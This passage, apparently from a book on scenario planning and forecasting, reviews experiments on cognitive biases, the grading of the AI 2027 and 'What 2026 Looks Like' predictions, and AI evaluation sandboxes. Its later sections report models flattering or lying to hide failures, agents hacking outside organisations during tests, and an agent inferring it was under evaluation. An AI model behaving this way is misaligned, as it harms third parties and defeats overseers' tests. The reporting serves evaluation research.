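The third student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), tested framing bias, the tendency to judge the same option differently depending on how it is described. For example, an identity check that "stops 90% of impostors" sounds better than one that "lets 10% through". Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario use reduced the bias, and the students reported making better decisions. The framing result is more valuable because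 people who put effort into a procedure have a reason to rate their decisions highly. Derbyshire and colleagues question how far either result applies to executives, who face messier problems than the students did.

### Attention to the worst case

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts, which managers would probably use otherwise. Participants used decision-support software to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. The software presented the uncertainty to some participants as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well over the whole range of futures. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to that group's greater attention to the worst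 cases.

That supports the main claim for scenario planning, that it leads people to robust choices. Whether the choices were better depends on how likely the worst cases are. In the bank's table of costs, the 48-hour hold costs 20 more than same-day dispatch in Quiet Year and 490 less in Fraud Season. If these were the only two possibilities and Fraud Season had probability $q$, the hold would have the lower expected cost when

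$$490q > 20(1-q)$$

or when $q$ is above about 4%. If Fraud Season has a 1% chance, attention to the worst case leads the bank to pay for protection that costs more than it saves on average. The bank might still want it, as people want insurance, but then it should know that it is paying a premium.

Reading one scenario can also affect how people judge another. The bank planners' cost estimate for Quiet Year, for example, shouldn't depend on whether they have just read Everything at Once. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts under one scenario changed when they had also seen the opposite one. A simple precaution is to have different people estimate the costs in different stories before anyone compares them.

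Extra scenarios can make routine decisions worse. In a production-planning experiment, participants who also received best-case and worst-case scenarios made less accurate forecasts and set production levels further from the optimum. They focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other, so they mistook chance variation for a trend. The bank would do better to use last year's numbers than scenarios when deciding how many replacement cards to print next month.

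### How detail makes a story seem likelier

If the earlier five-step story were extended to ten steps, each still 80% likely given the ones before, its probability would fall from about 33% to about 11%. If the bank's planners wrote three such ten-step stories, no two of which could both happen, the chance that one of them came true would be about 32%, leaving a chance of about 68% that events followed a course nobody had written down.

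Each step added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely, but readers tend to judge it more likely because the steps help explain one another. This is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events as more likely than one of the events alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named it, tested professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension has to happen in either case. But a suspension without a stated cause is hard to picture, and an invasion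 supplies a reason for it.

The error concerns the probability of the whole story. The story's outcome can be much likelier, because there may be many other ways to reach it. A bank that correctly gives the ten-step account of its fraud ring a probability of 11% shouldn't conclude that the probability of fraud losses is also 11%, since thieves who find no way through the chat agent might recruit somebody in the post room.

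Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning works by offsetting one bias with another. Managers are too sure that business will go on as usual, a vivid story makes a neglected alternative seem more likely than it is, and the two errors partly cancel. Derbyshire and colleagues think the evidence is turning against this explanation. They cite three studies by Phadnis and colleagues and a controlled experiment of their own, none of which found the effect. The Phadnis studies are weak evidence, however, because they measured confidence in recommendations and preferences among strategies, and never compared how likely people thought a story was with how likely they thought one of its parts was. Derbyshire and colleagues accept in *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation*, their reply to Schoemaker (2023), that the 1993 paper had not tested the idea directly either.

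Splitting an outcome into parts can raise its judged probability even without a story. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain this. In their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

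Under the theory, if $A$ consists of two separate possibilities $A_1$ and $A_2$, then $s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2)$. Mentioning the parts reminds people of evidence they had overlooked, or leads them to give the evidence more weight.

Suppose "a stranger gets a customer's card" has a support of 1 for the bank's managers, and "no stranger gets one" has a support of 4. They will give the failure a probability of 20%. A consultant then divides the failure into three routes: a caller with the right date of birth, a hijacked phone number and a dishonest employee. If the routes have supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 2 and the managers' estimate rises to 33%, although they have learned nothing new about the agent.

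Dividing an event into specific cases can raise people's estimate of its probability, and the higher estimate may be more accurate. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of over 90%. Dividing an event helps people who have overlooked real possibilities, but it misleads them when they divide only one of the outcomes they are comparing, as when a workshop lists eight ways for the agent to fail and leaves "nothing goes wrong" as a single line.

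Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found the same problem in experts. For Tetlock (2005), *Expert Political Judgment*, he compared experts' political and economic forecasts with events over almost 20 years. In separate experiments, he had specialists work through scenarios for places such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. As they considered more branches in greater detail, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%. The inflation was greatest among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and are generally the better forecasters, because they could imagine how almost any of the scenarios might come true. Their accuracy fell because many of the dramatic changes they now considered more likely never happened.

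A bank can guard against part of this by having its planners assign probabilities to all the outcomes at once and make them total 100%. According to *Better forecasting*, some forecasters in a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community received lessons in scenario development that covered this rule, along with assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training against common biases improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. These scores measure accuracy on real events, which most scenario experiments never do. However, the figure is for a whole training module and doesn't show how much scenarios contributed.

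### Asking for a surprising number

Planners usually ask for extreme but plausible outcomes, on the theory that "plausible" stretches people's thinking further than "probable". *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 264 university graduates recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of the forces behind Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with a recent value for each (2,989 deaths in a month and a median price of £264,244). Depending on their group, they were then asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" high and low values for a date some months ahead.

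| Wording | Average gap between high and low house price, simpler diagram | Average gap, more complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 |

The word "surprising" produced clearly wider ranges for house prices. The gap between "plausible" and "probable" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for Covid deaths. This is a problem for the standard procedure, in which planners use the word "plausible" to get people to think beyond what they already expect.

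The result for Covid deaths is less reliable. Among participants who saw the simpler diagram and gave "surprising" values, high estimates averaged about 41,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few very large answers must have pulled the average up. The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" ranges was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test.

The results may also simply reflect participants' understanding of the word "surprising". Someone asked for a surprising house price could write down £400,000 without believing it could happen or doing anything to prepare for it. The study didn't test whether wider ranges led to better decisions. Its participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario exercises can take groups several days.

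Participants recognised that some diagrams had more forces and causal links than others, but the extra complexity had no significant effect on their ranges. A planner who wants colleagues to consider more extreme outcomes may do better to change one word in the instructions than to add detail to the diagram.

### Forecasting by role-play

Role-play has a better record than written scenarios at predicting what people will decide in a conflict. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, published a test in 2002 that used six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. He disguised the conflicts, described each one to participants and gave them a list of decisions the parties might have reached. Some participants chose the decision they thought most likely. Others played the people involved and negotiated, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

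Unaided participants were right 28% of the time, about the same as chance. Professional game theorists were right 37% of the time and role-players 64%, although most of the role-players were students.

Green and J. Scott Armstrong, another forecasting researcher, later tested whether people could get the same benefit by thinking carefully about each party's point of view. Across nine conflicts, students who did this were right 33% of the time and more experienced participants 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. A likely reason is that one person can't keep track of how each side will react to the other's reactions, while several people acting out the conflict produce those reactions without having to predict them.

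These are large differences, but the number of conflicts is small. The 2002 test included 158 role-plays of only six situations, and repeating those role-plays would reveal little about how well the method predicts other conflicts. The researchers chose and described the conflicts after they had ended, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced which facts they gave the players. A role-play also takes several people perhaps an hour, and comparing it with one person's quick judgement doesn't show how well a group would have done by discussing the case for an hour without roles. Much of the evidence comes from the two researchers who recommend the method, so tests by others on unresolved conflicts would be more useful than further tests of the same kind.

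For the bank, role-play is most promising for questions such as whether a supplier would delay replacing its model if the bank threatened to leave. The players need to know roughly what each party wants and be able to act as that party would.

### The objection that scenarios cannot be tested this way

Many people who work with scenarios distrust experiments of this sort. They say that scenarios are not predictions, so scoring them for accuracy makes no sense. They also argue that scenarios work because managers spend days discussing their own company, with their own money and jobs at stake, and that removing these conditions to isolate a single cause removes what makes the method useful. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg made a similar argument about strategy research in 1977, saying that the laboratory eliminates the complexity that determines how organisations behave.

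Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) agree that scenario planning is a complex process whose parts may do little alone, but reply that researchers can test the parts without denying that the whole matters. They compare this to medicine, where a patient may receive both a drug and a social programme. Doctors can test each one alone and then test whether the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Experiments can likewise show what difference a particular part of scenario planning makes, while case studies can show how the process unfolded in one company.

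Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied why companies stick with a strategy after their market has changed. Company records suggested that past success was to blame. They then gave two groups the same management task, telling one that the company had done well and the other that it had done badly. The experiment confirmed that success itself made people slower to change course.

Experiments can test planners' claim that scenarios improve decisions, even though the objectors have a point about accuracy. Gong and colleagues measured which strategies people chose, and Phadnis and colleagues measured preferences for flexibility. Defenders who reject all such measures can't cite Shell as a success either, because a method can't be credited with successes if no result could count against it.

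The complaint that these experiments are unrealistic is stronger. Phadnis and colleagues say that their experts were not accountable for the advice they gave and used scenarios only once, while Shell uses them continually. In the student and online experiments, participants mostly worked on problems that were not their own. Derbyshire and colleagues don't think any experiment on scenario planning has both randomly sampled the people who would normally use it and randomly assigned some of them to a control group. They doubt this could be done inside one company, because managers in the two groups would talk to each other.

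They propose running the same exercise with real managers in several companies and looking for effects that appear in most of them. A control group might be possible at that scale. If forty banks wanted help with scenarios and the organisers could serve only twenty this year, a lottery could decide which went first. A year later, researchers could compare how many in each group had tested their off switch or kept enough staff to answer the phones.

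## AI scenarios checked against events

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, although most scenario planners would object to anyone grading their stories. *AI 2027*, the basis of one of the games described earlier, came out in April 2025 and follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote at the time that they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". They included enough dates and numbers for readers to check it.

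### Turning a story into claims

A grader starts by listing the scenario's predictions that have a date and an observable outcome. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that a set of tests passes. The previous best score was 72%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best actual result was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

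Grading even this claim requires some rules. Opus 4.1 came out in August, so it counts only if "mid-2025" includes that month. The grader must also decide how many attempts a model gets at each problem. In May 2025 Anthropic had reported 80.2% for another model, Claude Sonnet 4, by running several attempts in parallel and picking the most promising. With one attempt per problem, the score rose by 2.5 of the 13 points that the scenario predicted, or 19%. If parallel attempts count, it rose by 8.2 points, or 63%. A grader who chooses between these rules after seeing the results can make the forecast look bad or fairly good.

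The grader also needs a baseline. The simplest is to predict no change from 72%, which would have been off by 2.5 points under the stricter rule, compared with 10.5 for *AI 2027*. Respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 were also too optimistic, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that the overshoot is not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much. The benchmark may also be a poor measure. OpenAI said in 2026 that some of the benchmark's tests were flawed and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

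People often report a hit rate for forecasts of events that either happen or don't. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers 69 forecasts from an annual industry review, of which 33 (48%) came true and 13 partly did. Half credit for the partial hits raises the rate to 57%. *Predictions* rejects a coin flip as the baseline because most of the forecasts concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing within a year. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if each event had a 10% chance and poor if each had an 80% chance, so readers can't judge it unless someone wrote down the probabilities beforehand.

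Vague claims are harder to grade. *AI 2027* describes models that their developer "frequently" updates, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this as correct because releases had become more frequent. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog took it to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given a lower mark. One of the graders replied that continual learning doesn't appear in the scenario until early 2027. A grader can handle such claims by writing down a narrow and a broad reading and grading both. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay series that predicted human-level AI by 2027, also states what evidence would reverse each verdict. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

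Claims that seem precise can also turn out to be vague. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI proofs she decided she had been wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

A conditional claim should not be graded until its condition is met. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government orders a slowdown and superintelligence doesn't arrive when forecast, the forecasts can't be graded as right or wrong.

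### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised their results as a pace of progress, where 1 means that AI is advancing as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form, for a quantity that starts at $y_0$, the pace is

$$m=\frac{y_{\text{actual}}-y_0}{y_{\text{predicted}}-y_0}$$

This calculation gave 19% for SWE-bench. For something that grows by a constant percentage, such as revenue, using logarithms of the values makes more sense.

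The graders estimated that, for predictions up to the end of 2025, overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, whereas the scenario had a company reach that in June. The graders judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that gave their scenario lower scores, which is somewhat reassuring because they were assessing their own work.

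They also had to decide which of their own predictions to grade. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of coding task (in human working time) that the AI completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the scenario's underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace in a graph that the project had originally published. The graph contained an error, but readers in April 2025 could not have known that.

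The graders then used the pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the start moves to late 2027. The same adjustment moves the end to mid-2029. It assumes one multiplier applies to every development, including those that haven't begun.

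Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, objected that the 65% mostly reflects benchmarks and data centres. He considered the most important number to be what forecasters call uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help. The project's own grading put uplift at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that this was harsh, because he and his colleagues had since concluded that uplift in early 2025 was lower than they had thought.

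The choice of starting point can greatly change the measured pace of progress. Suppose, hypothetically, that forecasters estimated uplift at 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted 1.60 by December, but later decided that it was 1.05 in April and 1.35 in December. Measured from the original estimate, uplift rose by 0.05 of the predicted 0.30, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected estimate, it rose by the full 0.30. Both results are useful, because the forecasters predicted the size of the increase correctly but started from too high a level. That error still delays the scenario, which depends on uplift reaching a high level.

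By July 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90% in the latest grading on the project's list of posts. The estimate may have risen partly because they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Comparing the new range with the old 65% therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

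The largest error in August was about how much the public thinks about AI. The survey used to measure this had shown no increase. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader replied that forecasters who spend their days among people interested in AI should trust the survey over their impressions. One of the forecasters agreed that this is right for someone with no other evidence.

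The update also shows that verdicts on rough numbers can be lenient. *AI 2027* predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. One version of the update estimated the actual gap at about four months and another at about seven, and both called the prediction basically right.

### What the pace leaves out

Events can move more slowly than a scenario without its writers having forecast badly, if they never thought it the most likely course. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But in a reply to *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a set of rival predictions, one of the scenario's writers put it at roughly his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he gave about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. Progress at 65% of the scenario's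 pace would be a miss for the median forecast but quite ordinary under the 80th-percentile one.

The bigger limitation is that the scenario and its rivals predict similar things for the graded years, so accuracy in those years is weak evidence for the scenario. Until early 2027, it describes assistants improving, revenue growing and companies building data centres, which people who expect no superintelligence also predicted. Newman argues that the competing views predict nearly the same things until AI is much stronger. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, though it will need careful interpretation.

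The dates of the later chapters rest on a forecasting model that titotal, a pseudonymous critic, attacked in June 2025. In one version of that model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$T+0.9T+0.9^2T+\dots=\frac{T}{1-0.9}=10T$$

If $T$ is five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at a second or a week. The critic complained that this curve had little support in the data and largely determined the answer.

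Lifland and colleagues have conceded part of this, saying that people strongly disagree about how fast the curve bends and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They now also forecast from uplift and from company revenue, and the three methods give similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three and accept that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland never fully trusted the original model, which gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman programmer. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

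### The essay from 2021

An earlier, similar scenario by Kokotajlo, "What 2026 Looks Like", can be checked against a longer record. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and it describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside review, assessed 35 of its claims.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect | Share fully correct |
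|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The essay was less accurate about later years, but 44% of its claims about three years ahead were fully correct, which is striking for a detailed story. The marks are partly subjective. One reader of *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* thought a claim about fading hype in 2024 was completely right and deserved a better mark.

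Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026). He had foreseen that developers would train models to write notes to themselves before answering and then organise several models into what he called bureaucracies, now known as agent frameworks. He said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and he wrongly expected AI propaganda to divide Americans into separate internets by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right" before listing exceptions, such as US restrictions on chip exports, which came in 2022 rather than in 2024 as he had predicted. Scott Alexander, who wrote that verdict, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

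People are more likely to remember scenarios that did well, such as the essay and Shell's oil scenarios, so the essay's record is probably better than a typical scenario's. This selection bias affects *AI 2027* less because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions.

### Whether the stories named the failures

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes models in 2025 that tell researchers what they want to hear, fail at simple tasks, and lie in a few contrived demonstrations to hide their failures. It also describes models good enough at hacking and biology to help criminals. Flattery became a public problem within weeks of publication, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that praised its users excessively. But researchers had documented flattery by language models well before then, so the scenario deserves only modest credit for including it.

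The scenario was probably wrong about extreme behaviour in live use. In it, incidents as bad as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, no longer occur. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this only as a potential counterexample, because a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked. A developer who had relied on the scenario would still have been badly prepared for an incident like this.

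In *AI 2027*, a model that could break into servers and copy itself appears in January 2027. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The scenario included a relevant capability but dated it too late, and its account of 2025 and 2026 contains no agents that attack an outside company during an evaluation. It also describes its fictional AI company, OpenBrain, as secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues now doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are that secure, since neither company is secure against its own agents. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside review on a little-known site, argues that the alignment problems arrived before the capabilities.

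"What 2026 Looks Like" correctly predicted that safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could profit from treachery, and that people would then argue over the confusing results, as they did throughout 2025. It also predicted that chatbots would learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way their training rewarded. It did not predict the feedback loop that followed, in which people posted strange conversations with chatbots online and the posts became training data. Its most prominent warning about harm concerned propaganda.

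Both scenarios predicted capabilities better than failures. Grading may make this gap look larger, because benchmark scores are public while claims that a model is safe are hard to check. As a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out, nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes seriously wrong. The graders also counted bioweapon capabilities as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their precautions. Another reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing them.

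### Numerical forecasts by experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research organisation, collects probability forecasts rather than narrative scenarios. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the probability at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.84 on the question and the superforecasters about 0.95, both far worse than a guess of 50% would have scored. Both groups also underestimated progress on several benchmarks.

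One surprising event is weak evidence about calibration, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. The benchmark results make bad luck a less convincing explanation, but they aren't independent tests, because progress on different benchmarks has common causes. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts about AI. In 2026 it said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

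*AI 2027* mostly erred in the opposite direction from the panel, but the two addressed different questions, so the truth does not necessarily lie halfway between them. Even one group's errors can go both ways. Respondents to the survey on 2025 overestimated SWE-bench scores but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

The panel's errors are easy to see because each answer has a date, a probability and a rule for deciding what happened. Nobody has to debate what "frequently" meant. But the panel covers only what someone thought to ask. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't wonder how chatbots would come to describe themselves until his story reached the year when it mattered.

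### Scenario sets that cannot be wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. No observation in 2030 could contradict this forecast because it covers every possible outcome.

The range shows that experts disagree, and a government can use it to test a policy against each outcome, as the bank did with its four stories. But it doesn't help the government decide how much to spend on each possibility. For that, the experts would have to assign probabilities. Suppose one adviser gives accelerating progress a 30% chance and another gives it 10%. If progress does accelerate, the government has a reason to listen to the first adviser more next time, which it wouldn't have if both had only listed acceleration as a possibility.

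Narrowing the scenarios in a set can also make it more informative. For example, "progress continues" might mean that time horizons double every four to eight months until 2030. But events could then fall into the gaps between scenarios.

### Attaching questions to a story

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A better crystal ball*, proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners write several scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they find a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate whether it is approaching, because a single answer is weak evidence. Forecasters assign probabilities to the questions and update them as news arrives.

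The bank could do this with the warning signs it listed for Fraud Season. One question might be whether, before 1 November, any single address will receive cards for three unrelated customers. Suppose the planners give Fraud Season a 2% chance, and think this sign would appear with 60% probability if the story is under way and 5% otherwise. If it appears, the probability of Fraud Season becomes

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.60}{0.02\times 0.60+0.98\times 0.05}\approx 0.20$$

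That is well above the roughly 4% at which the 48-hour hold became worth its cost in the earlier comparison with Quiet Year, so the bank should start holding cards when it sees the sign. If the sign has not appeared by the end of 1 November, the probability falls to about 0.9%, and same-day dispatch remains cheaper on average.

Scoblic and Tetlock argued for their method but didn't report a controlled trial of it, and no published trial seems to have compared planners who use question clusters with planners who use scenarios alone. Tournaments have shown that people can forecast short-term questions well. It is less clear that anyone can pick short-term questions whose answers distinguish between the long-term scenarios.

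The Forecasting Research Institute has studied how to find such questions. Its researchers interview experts about what would change their minds on a distant outcome, and arrange the answers as a conditional tree, in which each branch states a probability given the events before it. A question is valuable if its answer would move the forecast a lot. If an outcome has probability $p$, and a question would change this to $p_1$ after a "yes" and $p_0$ after a "no", one measure of its value is the expected squared movement,

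$$V=q(p_1-p)^2+(1-q)(p_0-p)^2$$

where $q$ is the probability of a "yes". This equals the improvement the forecaster expects in her Brier score from learning the answer. Suppose the bank gives a 10% chance to a serious fraud loss. A question with even odds that would move this to 12% or 8% has a value of 0.0004. One with a 20% chance of a "yes" that would move it to 30% or 5% has a value of 0.01, which is 25 times as much.

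*Conditional Trees* (2024) drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight other forecasting specialists then estimated how much the answers would change their views. On a related measure, the average question from the trees that would resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. These results reflect what eight people expected to learn and don't show that the answers will improve their forecasts. Nobody can check the forecasts about 2100 for decades.

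In another of the institute's studies, published in 2025, the median biosecurity expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but test results suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The 1.5% estimate is much harder to check than the timing, because even if it was right, most years would pass without such an epidemic.

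## Experiments in purpose-built test environments

A set of questions was enough to test whether o3 could match a team of virologists. But agents take actions, so testers have to build an environment for them to act in, and its design affects how the agents behave.

### Building the environment

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an environment to find out whether models would attack outsiders while working on a hacking puzzle. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the environment. Each test gives the model a task, such as reading a protected file on one machine in an invented network. The instructions list the parts of the network the model may attack. The model has a command line and a tool for submitting its answer.

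AISI wanted to see what models do after many hours of failure, but producing those hours afresh for every run would be slow and expensive. Agents on long jobs regularly replace their history with a summary when it gets too long for them to process, so AISI had a language model write such summaries and started most tests from them. One published example covers more than 19 hours of supposed work and about 20 failed approaches. The tested model receives the summary as if it were its own notes, though it did none of the work.

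Other language models play the outsiders the tested model contacts, but nobody plays its boss. Whenever the tested model asks a question, it gets the same automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. Language models also write a plausible reply to each of its commands. The commands don't run on any machine, so an attempt to contact a website produces only text.

AISI logs the commands, the replies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It ran each of its 100 scenarios five times, because the same model can act differently each time. A program can grade a task with a definite end state by checking the submitted answer or the database. Deciding whether the model deceived somebody takes judgement, so AISI used language models as graders and had people check their verdicts. The grades record how far each run went, from harmless research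 on an outsider to an attempt to deliver harmful code.

Isolation also has to keep information about the test from the model. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Similarly, if a bank's test agent found the name of a testing company in a log file, it would have a clue that it was being tested.

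### Emulated tools, copied software and simulated networks

Language models can emulate almost any tool, which makes this the easiest kind of sandbox to set up. A new scenario needs only a few pages of text, and dangerous commands are harmless because nothing executes them. But the emulator makes mistakes. In the bank scenario, it might confirm an address change and then show the old address ten minutes later. AISI's emulator got details such as hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) wrong, so the researchers gave it small programs to calculate them. They also let it go back and rewrite a reply when the tested model noticed an error.

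A copy of real software, like the card-service application in *VAmoS Bench*, avoids such contradictions. But testers must set up and maintain the copy, and they must isolate it because the agent's commands actually run.

The most realistic tests use actual products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one set, FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, found several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Finding such a flaw also creates a risk, because other copies of the product have the same flaw until the maker fixes it.

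Cyber ranges are simulated networks of many working machines. A range can take months to build but may be cheap to run. AISI spent five months on its hardest range, Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra then cost $168. Models in these ranges use working attack tools, and only the range's isolation keeps them from reaching other people's computers. In 2026, several developers and AISI found that models had acted against real organisations or people during such tests.

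### Attacks on simulated networks

Most hacking tests set one self-contained problem. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that these tests don't measure whether a model can chain many tasks together, as an actual operation requires. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete a 32-step chain only about 19% of the time.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps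 shows how far a model got even when it didn't finish.

Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a better result. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but could not say how the model would do against good defences.

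Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. It got stuck on the office computers that come before the industrial systems, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment.

### What ten attempts allow

The 3 successes in 10 do not mean that the model's true rate is 30%. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate which true rates fit a result reasonably well. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent attempts, it runs between

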